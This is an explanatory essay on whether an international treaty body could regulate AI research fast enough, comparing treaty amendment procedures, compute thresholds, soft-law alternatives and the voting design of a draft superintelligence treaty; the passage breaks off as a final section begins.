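# Whether a treaty body can keep pace with AI research, and how it could rule on contested research case by case

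## What a treaty body is and what keeping pace would require

A treaty body is an organisation or committee that states create through a treaty or formally attach to one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is a large example. Several groups have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from one of these groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Such a body would limit certain AI research, revise the limits as the field changed, and answer researchers who asked whether a project was allowed.

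No existing international body can approve or refuse an AI research project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mapped what international institutions did about AI and found some that built consensus or set standards, but none that monitored compliance.

### How states make and change a treaty

Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its wording, and then governments sign it. For most major treaties, signing shows that a state intends to proceed toward ratification and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but only ratification binds the state to the rules. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between the two steps gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that has ratified the treaty is a party to it. The treaty usually enters into force once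 a set number of states have ratified it, which can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these procedures, was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

An amendment needs the same formalities as the original treaty and, where the treaty lays down no procedure of its own, the consent of every party. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer is more lenient. Its secretariat must circulate a proposed amendment six months before the meeting that votes on it, three quarters of the parties must then ratify it, and it takes effect ninety days later. These waiting periods add up to about nine months, not counting the time parliaments need. According to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties, an amendment usually binds only the states that accepted it, so different parties can be bound by different versions of the same treaty.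 If the treaty restricted research, the old version might still apply in the country where somebody wanted to do the work.

A treaty's organs run it between amendments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has a typical set. Every party has a seat in its Conference, which most other treaties call a conference of the parties. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council and reviews scientific developments that could affect the treaty. The 41-member Council handles business that cannot wait for the full Conference. A Technical Secretariat of paid staff carries out inspections. The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board, whose experts advise but do not vote. The United Nations has a scientific panel for AI too, which assesses evidence but has no power over research. Human-rights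 lawyers use "treaty body" more narrowly, for committees of independent experts who monitor how states carry out a treaty.

### Where a rule can sit

How fast a treaty body can act depends a good deal on where its founders wrote the rule down. There are roughly four places.

| Layer | What it might hold in an AI treaty | Who has to agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | A duty to prevent the training of dangerous models | Most or all parties, each by ratifying |
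| Annex | The numerical limit on training; the list of restricted research | The parties, in some treaties simply by not objecting |
| Technical guidance | How to count the computation in an unusual training run | The secretariat or an expert committee |
| Ruling on one case | Whether one laboratory may run one experiment | A review panel, or the officials it advises |

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows the difference between the top two rows. Any party may propose an amendment to the text, but a special conference can consider it only if a third of the parties support doing so, and no sooner than 60 days after the proposal is circulated. A single negative vote at the conference defeats the amendment. If it passes, every state that voted for it must ratify it before it takes effect.

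Administrative and technical changes to the annexes have a quicker route. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 days to recommend for or against it. The parties then have 90 days to object. If the Council recommended the change and no party objects, the change is approved without ratification and takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period. The first two periods start together, so the process takes about a year if every step runs to its limit. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this route in October 2018 for a proposal that became the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*.

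Under tacit acceptance, a legal device that treats silence as consent, a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a stricter version, in which one objection stops the change for every party and sends it to the next session of the Conference.

Further down, even fewer people must agree. Staff can issue guidance without asking any government to vote, and a panel that rules on one experiment has to persuade only its own members. A mistaken ruling also affects only one laboratory, so states have less reason to insist on a veto over it. But a lower layer can only work within what the higher ones allow. If a treaty covers the training of AI models but not chip design, guidance can't add chip design. States also keep what they care about most out of the quick procedure, as the parties to the chemical convention did with parts of the annexes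 on confidentiality and on short-notice inspections.

Authority to change rules without a new treaty is a delegated power, which domestic and regional law also use. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for identifying the most capable models and requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Act shows that legislators can write such a clause for AI, but it is weaker evidence that rival powers would sign one, because the EU has its own parliament and courts.

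### Training compute and why a limit on it ages

That number is an amount of training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which measures how many of these operations a machine performs per second.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as simple decision rules under which whoever exceeds a set value faces more scrutiny. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Treaty proposals go further and forbid training above some level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure, and the prohibitions start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

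Scher and colleagues set the draft treaty's limit at 10^24 FLOP. They calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would need two years to reach that limit. The same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, in about a week. The largest training run recorded by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five hundred times the draft's limit.

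Regulators like compute because they can measure it, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But nobody fears arithmetic as such. The number stands in for what the finished model can do, and the link between the two keeps moving, because of algorithmic progress: improvement in methods that lets the same training compute produce a more capable model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a neat case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on a standard test of knowledge, and the two took the same amount of compute to train. (The term is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better training data.)

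Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today, and better methods cut that requirement tenfold each year, to 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would cover the model today, but from next year the model could be trained without breaking the ban. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that the treaty body has to keep lowering the threshold, and that the falling requirement brings the model within reach of chip clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough, compute limits would probably stop working at any threshold.

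This is why treaty proposals cover research as well as the training of large models. A body that can slow the discovery of methods that need less compute makes its own thresholds last longer. Limits on compute may themselves slow this discovery, since researchers need compute to develop and test their ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, but how much they slow it is uncertain. Restricting research directly also brings a difficulty that restricting compute does not, because an official can count operations, but whether a research idea is dangerous is often a matter of opinion.

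### Three projects that a panel might have to judge

Research is contested when informed people disagree about how dangerous it is or whether a restriction covers it. Three invented projects, judged under the rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues, show how the disagreement arises. The draft would sort restricted research into controlled work, which may go ahead under monitoring, and prohibited work, which may not.

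A university group has an idea for choosing training data that might let a general-purpose language model reach its usual ability with a third less compute. The draft restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop very powerful general systems. A reduction of a third is useful but hardly dramatic. Yet three or four such reductions in a row would cut the compute needed by well over half, and the group cannot know before it runs the experiment whether the true figure is a third or nine tenths. The dispute over this project is about how large a reduction counts as dramatic, and who bears the risk of a larger reduction than expected.

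In the second project, a small company wants to train one model across several hundred ordinary computers in different cities, over normal internet connections. Its customers are universities that could pool their machines without needing a data centre. The draft restricts distributed training that would let someone build dangerous systems outside monitored facilities, and a method that copes well with slow, scattered machines is well suited to that. Everyone can agree on what the method does and that the company's purpose is honest, and still disagree about the ruling, because the worry is what other people who read the paper might do with the method.

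Finally, a hospital laboratory is building a model to detect a rare heart condition. Because few patients have the condition, the team has devised a way for the model to learn from a handful of examples. The draft lists medical diagnosis as unrestricted research, provided the work does not advance general capabilities. But the method is not specific to hearts, and applied to a general model, it might be a larger advance than anything the university group has in mind. The project may therefore fall under the restriction despite its medical purpose, and the laboratory's own doctors may be poorly placed to tell whether it does.

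Someone has to answer these people. A case-by-case ruling is an answer about one proposal, whether advisory or binding. A review panel is a group of experts that examines individual proposals and issues these rulings.

### Two lags and a test

Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it. Writers on regulation call this the pacing problem, and for a treaty body it has two parts.

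Rule lag is the time from a technical change that makes a rule inadequate until a corrected rule takes effect. It includes the months when only one company knows about the new method, as well as the time needed to draft the correction, vote on it and bring it into force. The year that the chemical convention allows for an annex change is therefore only the later part of a rule lag. Case lag is the time from a researcher's question or proposal to the body's answer. For the heart laboratory, it is the wait between submitting the plan and learning whether work can start.

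The sensible test of whether a rule keeps pace is whether the treaty body can correct it before the technology defeats it. By this test, a slow body may be adequate for a slow technology. A rule becomes inadequate when it no longer leaves the safety margin its drafters wanted, and it is defeated when people can obey it and still do what it was meant to prevent. The treaty body has the time between those two points to correct the rule.

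If the body sets a compute threshold at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs, and methods improve by a constant factor each year, the margin lasts log(10) ÷ log(yearly factor) years. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly factor that run from 3 to 60. The margin lasts about two years at 3, one year at 10, and less than seven months at 60. If the body used the chemical convention's one-year annex procedure, started at once and met no objections, the correction would arrive about a year early at a factor of 3, just as the margin ran out at 10, and some five months late at 60. The new limit would also have to allow for progress made during the procedure. Whether the procedure is fast enough therefore depends on the yearly factor, which researchers know only to within a factor of twenty.

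A ruling on a single project can also come too late. If the university group waits eight months for permission and a laboratory elsewhere publishes the same method in the sixth month, the ruling no longer protects anyone, and the group has given up its chance to publish first for nothing.

A body can do well on one lag and badly on the other. If it revises its threshold every month but takes a year over each proposal, its general rules are up to date, but the heart laboratory gives up or stops asking. If it replies within a week by consulting a three-year-old list of dangerous methods, researchers get quick answers, but it would approve a project whose danger was not foreseen when the list was written. The two lags may need separate remedies, with faster votes among governments to update the list and more reviewers to speed up decisions on proposals.

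People disagree about whether any treaty body could meet both requirements. Some think such bodies are too slow for AI, whatever their design. Others think they are slow because they habitually consult every state, and that a small body with delegated powers could keep up. Those who want a treaty body must still choose between fixed limits that anyone can look up and case-by-case rulings, which can fit a project like the hospital's but take time and expert judgement. Still others object to the whole arrangement because they think research should not need outside approval.

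## The view that treaty bodies are too slow for AI

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the best-known statement of the pacing problem in 2011. He described societies facing "successive waves of technical change", as Tekla Emborg recounts in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). He argued that legislators write laws as if technology will stand still, while the legislatures, agencies and courts that could correct those laws are getting slower.

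American law has many examples of rules that went out of date. In 1990 Congress set a scale of duties for regions with too much ozone in the air. It tied the scale to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale no longer made sense, and lawsuits followed. The Delaney Clause of 1958 stayed out of date for longer. It banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. They soon came to suspect that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could do that. Congress did not act until 1996, when it relaxed the rule only for pesticide residues.

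Marchant thinks AI is an even harder case. He wrote in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that its development "far exceeds the capability of any traditional regulatory system to keep up". In *Soft law* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2017), he and Braden Allenby judged treaties "too resource-intensive and difficult to be effective for most technologies" and pointed to the trouble states have had with cybersecurity. People outside the United States share the worry. Lan Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the pacing problem probably the greatest obstacle to practical AI governance, according to the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. The United Nations' scientific panel for AI has given a similar warning.

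David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, had made a related argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, whole industries depend on it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), on the blog Technology Liberation Front. Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem in a way that matters for a treaty body, though the blog treats them as the same. A body that could change its rules overnight would have solved Marchant's problem but would still face Collingridge's, because it would not know which change to make.

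The European Union ran into both problems with its AI Act. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, covered systems built for specific purposes and had no category for general-purpose models. Adding one would probably have been easy, since few companies were selling such models, but the drafters did not see the need. By December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the need was obvious, and negotiators were still fighting over these models in the final weeks. Mistral AI, a French developer that did not exist in 2021, fiercely resisted the new rules and sought exemptions for open-source models (Harris and Deb, 2024, *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*).

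### Where the time goes

Suppose a company finds a training method so efficient that it uses up a compute threshold's whole safety margin at once. The ordinary way to correct the limit is a ratified amendment, and five things must happen before that amendment applies to a laboratory.

Someone outside the company must notice the method, which the company has a strong commercial reason to keep secret. The treaty body may therefore learn of it only when another laboratory publishes something similar, or when an inspector finds a model far more capable than its training compute would explain.

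Experts must then agree on what the method means. It may work on small models and fail on large ones, or save a lot on its own but little in combination with methods already in use. Settling this takes experiments, so some of the delay is honest scientific work, though not all of it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces most of the bitterest environmental disputes of the past half century to the discovery of a new way that something familiar did harm, such as refrigerants damaging the ozone layer. In such disputes, sincere doubts about the science mix with arguments from people whose business the finding threatens, and outsiders have trouble telling them apart.

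Negotiation is political throughout. A lower limit heavily burdens states whose companies train models near it but doesn't affect states without such companies. Governments also trade concessions across issues, so a technical correction may have to wait until they settle an unrelated dispute.

After that, each government seeks approval at home. Legislatures take up only a few subjects in a session and tend to choose those in the news. They are unlikely to take up a treaty amendment that replaces one large number with another unless something has gone wrong. Research advances during this delay but does not add to it.

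Finally, countries have to write the new limit into national law, because treaties seldom bind laboratories directly. In the United States, an agency must back a new regulation with enough analysis to survive a court challenge, and this burden has grown so much that lawyers there speak of the "ossification" of rule-making. Officials therefore end up enforcing a limit that negotiators chose some years earlier, based on even older experiments.

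Noticing the method and working out what it means are scientific problems. These problems, which secrecy and lobbying make worse, would delay a national agency just as much. National law-making slows any regulator too. A treaty adds two further steps, negotiation and ratification, which are political.

The process can be slow even without ratification, as international standards show. The ITU reports that Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, complained about the AI risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). He said it took four to five years to develop, which he thought far too long. Four years is plausible and five is slightly too many, since the committee behind the standard, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), first met in April 2018 and the standard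 came out on 6 February 2023. The same committee's standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), went faster. Its record runs from August 2020 to December 2023, about three years and four months, and more than two years of that passed before there was a draft for public comment.

Neither document needed ratification, and organisations are free to ignore both. They still took years because experts from many countries had to agree on a text. A compute threshold that took four years to correct would be useless, because even at Barnett's lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall about eightyfold in that time.

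### What the critics of treaties want instead

Marchant saw two ways to close the gap, which were to slow the science down or to make the law quicker. He thought history made slowing very unlikely for any technology with economic or military value. A treaty that restricts AI research attempts exactly that, so people who share his reading of history look elsewhere. (Emborg doesn't share it entirely. She thinks lawmakers give up a useful lever when they dismiss the idea, and wants them to study an emergency brake on the most capable models.)

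Marchant prefers soft law, meaning standards, guidelines and codes of conduct that create expectations without legal force. A group can publish a guideline as soon as its members agree and replace it when it becomes outdated. He defends soft law modestly, writing in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* that it "may be the worst form of governance, except for all the others", an adaptation of Churchill's remark about democracy. Thierer is more enthusiastic in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*. He argues that Congress has stopped keeping up, that the agencies it delegates to are also overwhelmed, and that informal arrangements are already filling the gap.

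A drawback of soft law is that many bodies soon produce a great deal of it without consulting one another. Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach therefore proposed a governance coordinating committee for each emerging technology, in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). Each committee would bring together the people and proposals concerned with its technology and leave regulation to others. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) extended the plan to AI, with national and international committees.

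Others would rather strengthen national or regional regulators. Emborg backs a proposal for a central AI office for Europe that would work closely with the developers of the largest models and could order temporary measures in an emergency. Such an office needs no foreign government's consent and can get an answer from a company within a week.

The most unusual alternative is a market in regulation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) observe that governments lack the expertise to turn public demands into technical rules, while companies have the expertise but do not answer to voters. Under their proposal, a government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private firms to secure them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these firms. The firms would write the detailed rules, check compliance and compete with each other to do this well, under government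 supervision. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* calls this a three-party model. A version reached the California legislature as SB 813, a bill that offered companies some protection from lawsuits if they complied, according to Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*.

Under this plan, the university group with the cheaper training method would take its question to a licensed firm. The firm would have a commercial reason to answer quickly, but also to answer yes, since the group could go to another firm. Much therefore depends on how strictly the government supervises the firms. Hadfield and Freedman, one of whom helped invent the plan, similarly accept in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that some things can be done only by a government, not by private governance.

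In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects on society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still pass through clinical trials that take years. Two of the three had compared AI with electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

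On this account, society has more time than the pacing problem suggests, and should use it to reform institutions and build resilience, roughly the ability to absorb harm and recover. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on preventing access to them. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

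### How much the argument proves

Most of the evidence for the pacing problem comes from national legislatures, agencies and courts. The ozone scale and the Delaney Clause, for example, were acts of Congress. When people who hold this view discuss treaties, they mostly discuss the difficulty of creating one. Harris and Deb warn that setting up a stable intergovernmental body for AI could take years or even decades, and propose that charitable foundations fund an interim one immediately. *Soft Law in International AI Governance*, from the Carnegie Council, likewise stresses how hard it would be to establish any new international mechanism with enforcement powers. These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty body will exist soon. But they are little evidence of how quickly it could change a number once it existed, because states have to found it only once.

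Some changes to a treaty also skip some of the five steps. Technical changes to the annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, need no ratification. The time such changes have taken varies a good deal between treaties. Marchant, the person most associated with the pacing problem, did not think that every international body had to be slow. His 2011 list of remedies included independent institutions with the authority to decide. One of his examples was an international body, ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names and credits its independence for its ability to respond quickly.

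Critics reply, with good reason, that a government unwilling to ratify a lower threshold can usually object to it under a quicker procedure too, so the procedure is quick only while the parties agree. The ISO and IEC committee shows that agreement can take a long time even when the result isn't binding. Whether a treaty body can keep pace therefore depends largely on whether states would let a smaller group overrule them, and the pacing problem alone doesn't determine whether they would.

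Collingridge's dilemma is also weaker than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares it with about forty years of experience and finds that its extreme form, in which control always comes too early or too late, is false. For example, regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts such late regulation as a success only where the damage builds up gradually and people can undo it, which may not be true of the worst outcomes that AI treaties are meant to prevent. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted people to favour decisions they could later correct, and to keep several technical options open so that no single one became indispensable. A compute threshold in an annex fits that advice better than one in the treaty text.

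According to the same article, risks that arise in research have been easier to control than risks from products already on sale, because public funders can attach conditions or halt a line of work, and because the researchers are few and know each other. This fits AI research at a university better than at a large company, which pays for its own experiments and may not publish them. The article also lists AI among the hardest technologies to control, because the term covers so many different activities. A legal definition of such a technology tends to include harmless work and miss dangerous work, and small technical advances get round it, as happened with early attempts to ban cloning. The hospital's heart model shows how this problem would arise under an AI treaty.

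The alternatives to a treaty body can also be slow. The European Union took from 2021 to June 2024 to pass its AI Act, even though it didn't have to persuade any foreign power. An American president can act faster by executive order, but the next president can cancel it. The main order on AI, issued in October 2023, was cancelled in January 2025. Wallach and Marchant were still proposing their coordinating committees three years after they first suggested them. A legislature would have to create a market in regulation, and Hadfield and Clark (2026) still present theirs as a proposal in *Regulatory Markets*. Resilience depends on hospitals, power companies and governments changing how they work, a process that Kapoor and colleagues consider slow.

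Their argument about effects also gives a treaty body less time than it seems to, because a body that limits training has to keep up with laboratory research, where they too expect rapid progress. Slow adoption delays only the dangers that depend on it, such as the disruption of a profession. A model that helped one person make a weapon could do its damage before AI was widely adopted.

The weakest point in the case against treaties is that none of the alternatives binds a rival state. Companies can move to escape regulation, or threaten to. Harris and Deb recall that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of withdrawing its products from Europe over the AI Act, and took it back after a European commissioner called his bluff. Harris and Deb, who are as worried about slowness as anyone, conclude that governments have to regulate together. Marchant gives international competition as one of his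 reasons for preferring soft law, since governments hesitate to hold back their own industries while others press ahead. But a government that hesitates for that reason might accept a limit if its rivals accepted the same one and it could check that they kept to it. Unlike a voluntary standard, a treaty could give it that assurance, though only about the states that joined.

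## The view that a small body with delegated powers can keep up

Those who disagree think a body for AI could drop most of the consultation that slows other treaty bodies and leave technical decisions to a few officials, whom only the most powerful members could overrule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft treaty language limiting AI training, using principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Another proposal, announced under the title *New AI safety treaty paper out*, is meant to provide "a flexible structure that can adapt to ongoing research" and would need both the United States and China as parties.

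Scher and colleagues published the most detailed design, a draft agreement of fifteen articles with commentary, in November 2025. They reason that an agreement responds fastest when as few parties as possible have to approve a change. They call their numbers best guesses and don't believe governments would sign the draft today.

### Two governments and a technical body

Article III creates two organs. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others later. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections, and must do so by consensus. Other states that join accept the same limits and may be invited to take part in debates, but they have no vote.

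The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Its divisions track chips, check what the chips are doing, test models and maintain the restrictions on research. The Council appoints the technical body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Each Council member can veto any decision of the technical body.

This arrangement avoids much of the delay of an ordinary treaty amendment. Only two governments have to negotiate, and no ratification is needed, since even an amendment to the articles takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. The other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore them. Their one regular chance to discuss the whole agreement is a review conference every three years.

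The draft also sets short deadlines for disputes. A government that another party suspects of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the chemical convention. Once the Council orders an inspection, the host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

Each party still has to create or empower a domestic agency and pass whatever statutes it needs to punish people who do restricted research. If the technical body changed a limit overnight, a laboratory's government might need months to make the new limit enforceable in its courts, unless its statute referred to whatever limit the body had last announced. The draft leaves it to the parties to deal with this delay.

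### Limits, a list of approved techniques, and exceptions

In August 2025, the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP was slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly to leave room for better algorithms. They would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

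A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot take those copies back, but it can stop people with large clusters from making the models much more capable, which is the purpose of the lower limit.

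Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead under supervision. The developer must first report the code, the data and the expected compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission, although the restrictions on research still apply.

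These rules depend on knowing where the chips are, so the draft also requires every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips to move into a monitored facility within 120 days. The technical body may have to lower that number, perhaps to eight.

Supervised runs may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. Inspectors check the code against the list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing restricted research.

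A body that sometimes falls behind could manage much more easily with a whitelist than with a compute threshold. A developer can do dangerous work while obeying an outdated threshold, whereas an outdated whitelist holds back useful work by keeping new methods out of supervised training until the technical body adds them. This would frustrate the university group with the cheaper way of choosing data, which could not use its method in a supervised run, however harmless, until the body had listed it. The whitelist offers no protection below 10^22 FLOP, so it would become less valuable as small runs became more powerful.

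The technical body may also grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. Either Council member can veto a carve-out. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the technical body will approve a smaller one. The hospital's heart model might benefit. Carve-outs let the body keep a strict general limit without rewriting it each time it blocks something harmless, provided that neither power suspects the other of using medicine as a cover.

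### Changing the rules in ordinary times and in an emergency

The technical body can revise definitions and thresholds as AI changes. Article XIII helps it recognize when revisions are needed by letting it test models from declared training runs and see what capabilities a given amount of compute now produces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft, describes most such updates as subject to the Council's veto. A revision therefore appears to stand unless the United States or China objects. This would be a form of tacit acceptance by those two parties alone, although the draft sets no deadline for objecting.

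If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus.

Suppose tests on a supervised model show on 1 March that a new training method needs only a tenth of the usual compute. The Director-General could lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that afternoon, and the two governments would have until the end of the month to decide whether to keep it there. The chemical convention's annex procedure would take about a year to make the same change. Even at the highest estimate Barnett cites, a sixtyfold improvement a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall by less than a third in thirty days. The clause is therefore fast enough if the Director-General knows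 about the method and the Council then agrees.

The text is unclear about research. Article III lets the body use the ordinary procedure to propose changes to the technical definitions in Articles IV to VII, IX and X. It does not list Article VIII, which contains the restrictions on research. Read literally, the text would let the body change the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days in an emergency, but not propose a lasting change through the ordinary procedure.

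This omission is probably a drafting gap. Article VIII directs the body's Research Controls division to modify the definition of restricted research as conditions change, and says that such changes should follow the process in Article III, which would be pointless if that process did not apply. The commentary on Article XIII is also written as if the process applies, and Article III of an earlier version includes Article VIII in its list. Article XIV of the new version repeats the omission, but its list begins with "such as" and so may not be complete.

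A real treaty would have to close this gap, which would be easy. Otherwise, a government that disliked a new restriction could plausibly argue that the technical body had no authority to make it.

The size of the Research Controls division could also slow its decisions. Every party sends a representative to it, so if nearly all states joined, as Scher and colleagues hope, it could have more than a hundred members. They would have to define restricted research and answer researchers' questions about it, but the draft does not explain how they would reach a decision. Two governments could settle a number within days, but a hundred representatives discussing what counts as a dramatic saving in compute would be much more like the standards committees that took years to agree on a text.

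### What one veto can do

Either Council member can end an emergency change by withholding its approval on the thirtieth day. In the example above, China might do this because it thought the new method less impressive than the tests suggested, or because a Chinese company was about to train a model at 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The ceiling would then go back to 10^24. The text does not settle whether a member could use its general veto to end the change sooner, or whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on the thirty-first day.

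One member can also stop the technical body from loosening the limits by raising a threshold. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength, since it protects the limits from short-term pressure. Although the veto applies equally to tightening and loosening, a deadlock in the Council weakens the agreement as long as algorithms keep improving, because a fixed threshold permits more capable models each year. This happens without anyone having voted for it. The drafters could make a deadlock favour caution by letting an emergency tightening continue until both members agreed to lift it. That would give the Director-General a great deal of power over two nuclear-armed states, which may be why the draft limits emergency tightening to thirty days.

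The inspectors' power to refuse training runs reduces this problem. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs the consent of both the American and the Chinese inspector. If China blocked the lower ceiling, the United States could instruct its inspectors to refuse every run above 10^23 FLOP, which would have nearly the same effect. China could retaliate by refusing American runs, and the result would probably be less training everywhere. That would hurt business but do little to undermine the treaty's purpose of preventing dangerous training.

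Inspectors can't make up for a veto outside the supervised range, though. If a new method made runs below 10^22 FLOP dangerous, the Council would have to lower the threshold for supervision, and perhaps the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster as well. A lasting restriction on a new line of research that involves only small experiments would also need the Council. The veto therefore does the most harm when a discovery makes modest hardware dangerous, which is the case the emergency clause seems designed for.

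Dependence on the Council may also make the Director-General cautious. Both governments must agree to a second term, so a Director-General who wants one has reason to avoid offending either. But removing a Director-General also seems to require both governments to agree, which gives some protection to one who no longer wants a second term.

### An earlier version with majority voting

The same institute had earlier published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a larger council and no vetoes. Both versions have the same thresholds and thirty-day emergency clause.

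| Matter | Earlier version | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Keeping an emergency change after thirty days | A majority of members voting | Both members |
| Short-notice inspection | A majority | Both members |
| Carve-out | Two thirds of the council | The technical body grants it; either member can veto |
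| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Goes ahead if the agency has not replied within thirty days, unless it takes more time | Needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector |

In the earlier version, the council seeks consensus on a proposed change and votes if it has found none after 24 hours. Two thirds of the fifteen members make a quorum, so with ten present, six votes could keep an emergency limit in force over the objections of both the United States and China. This version is plainly better for tightening a limit against the wishes of one powerful state, even though its council is more than seven times as large. A council's speed depends mostly on how many members can block a decision, and no member of the larger council can do so alone.

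The two leading AI powers also seem much less likely to join the earlier version than the revision. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making in the revision reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and that no agreement would be viable without both countries. The revision gave up the ability to overrule a reluctant power to improve the chance that the power would sign. The earlier version also had a conference of all the parties, which met at least once a year and had power over the annexes. Smaller states lost that forum when the institute rewrote the draft.

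The two versions also differ on what happens when the agency does not answer. In the earlier one, a training run was approved by default after thirty days without an answer. This put only a very weak limit on case lag, because the agency could extend the period as often as it liked, and the developer's only recourse was to appeal. The later version has no such default, so a developer may wait indefinitely if its inspectors never decide.

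### Slowing the research that the rules must follow

Scher and colleagues' main argument on pace is that slowing the science should make it easier to speed up the law. Their draft tries to do both, following Marchant's two remedies. The argument does not depend on voting procedures.

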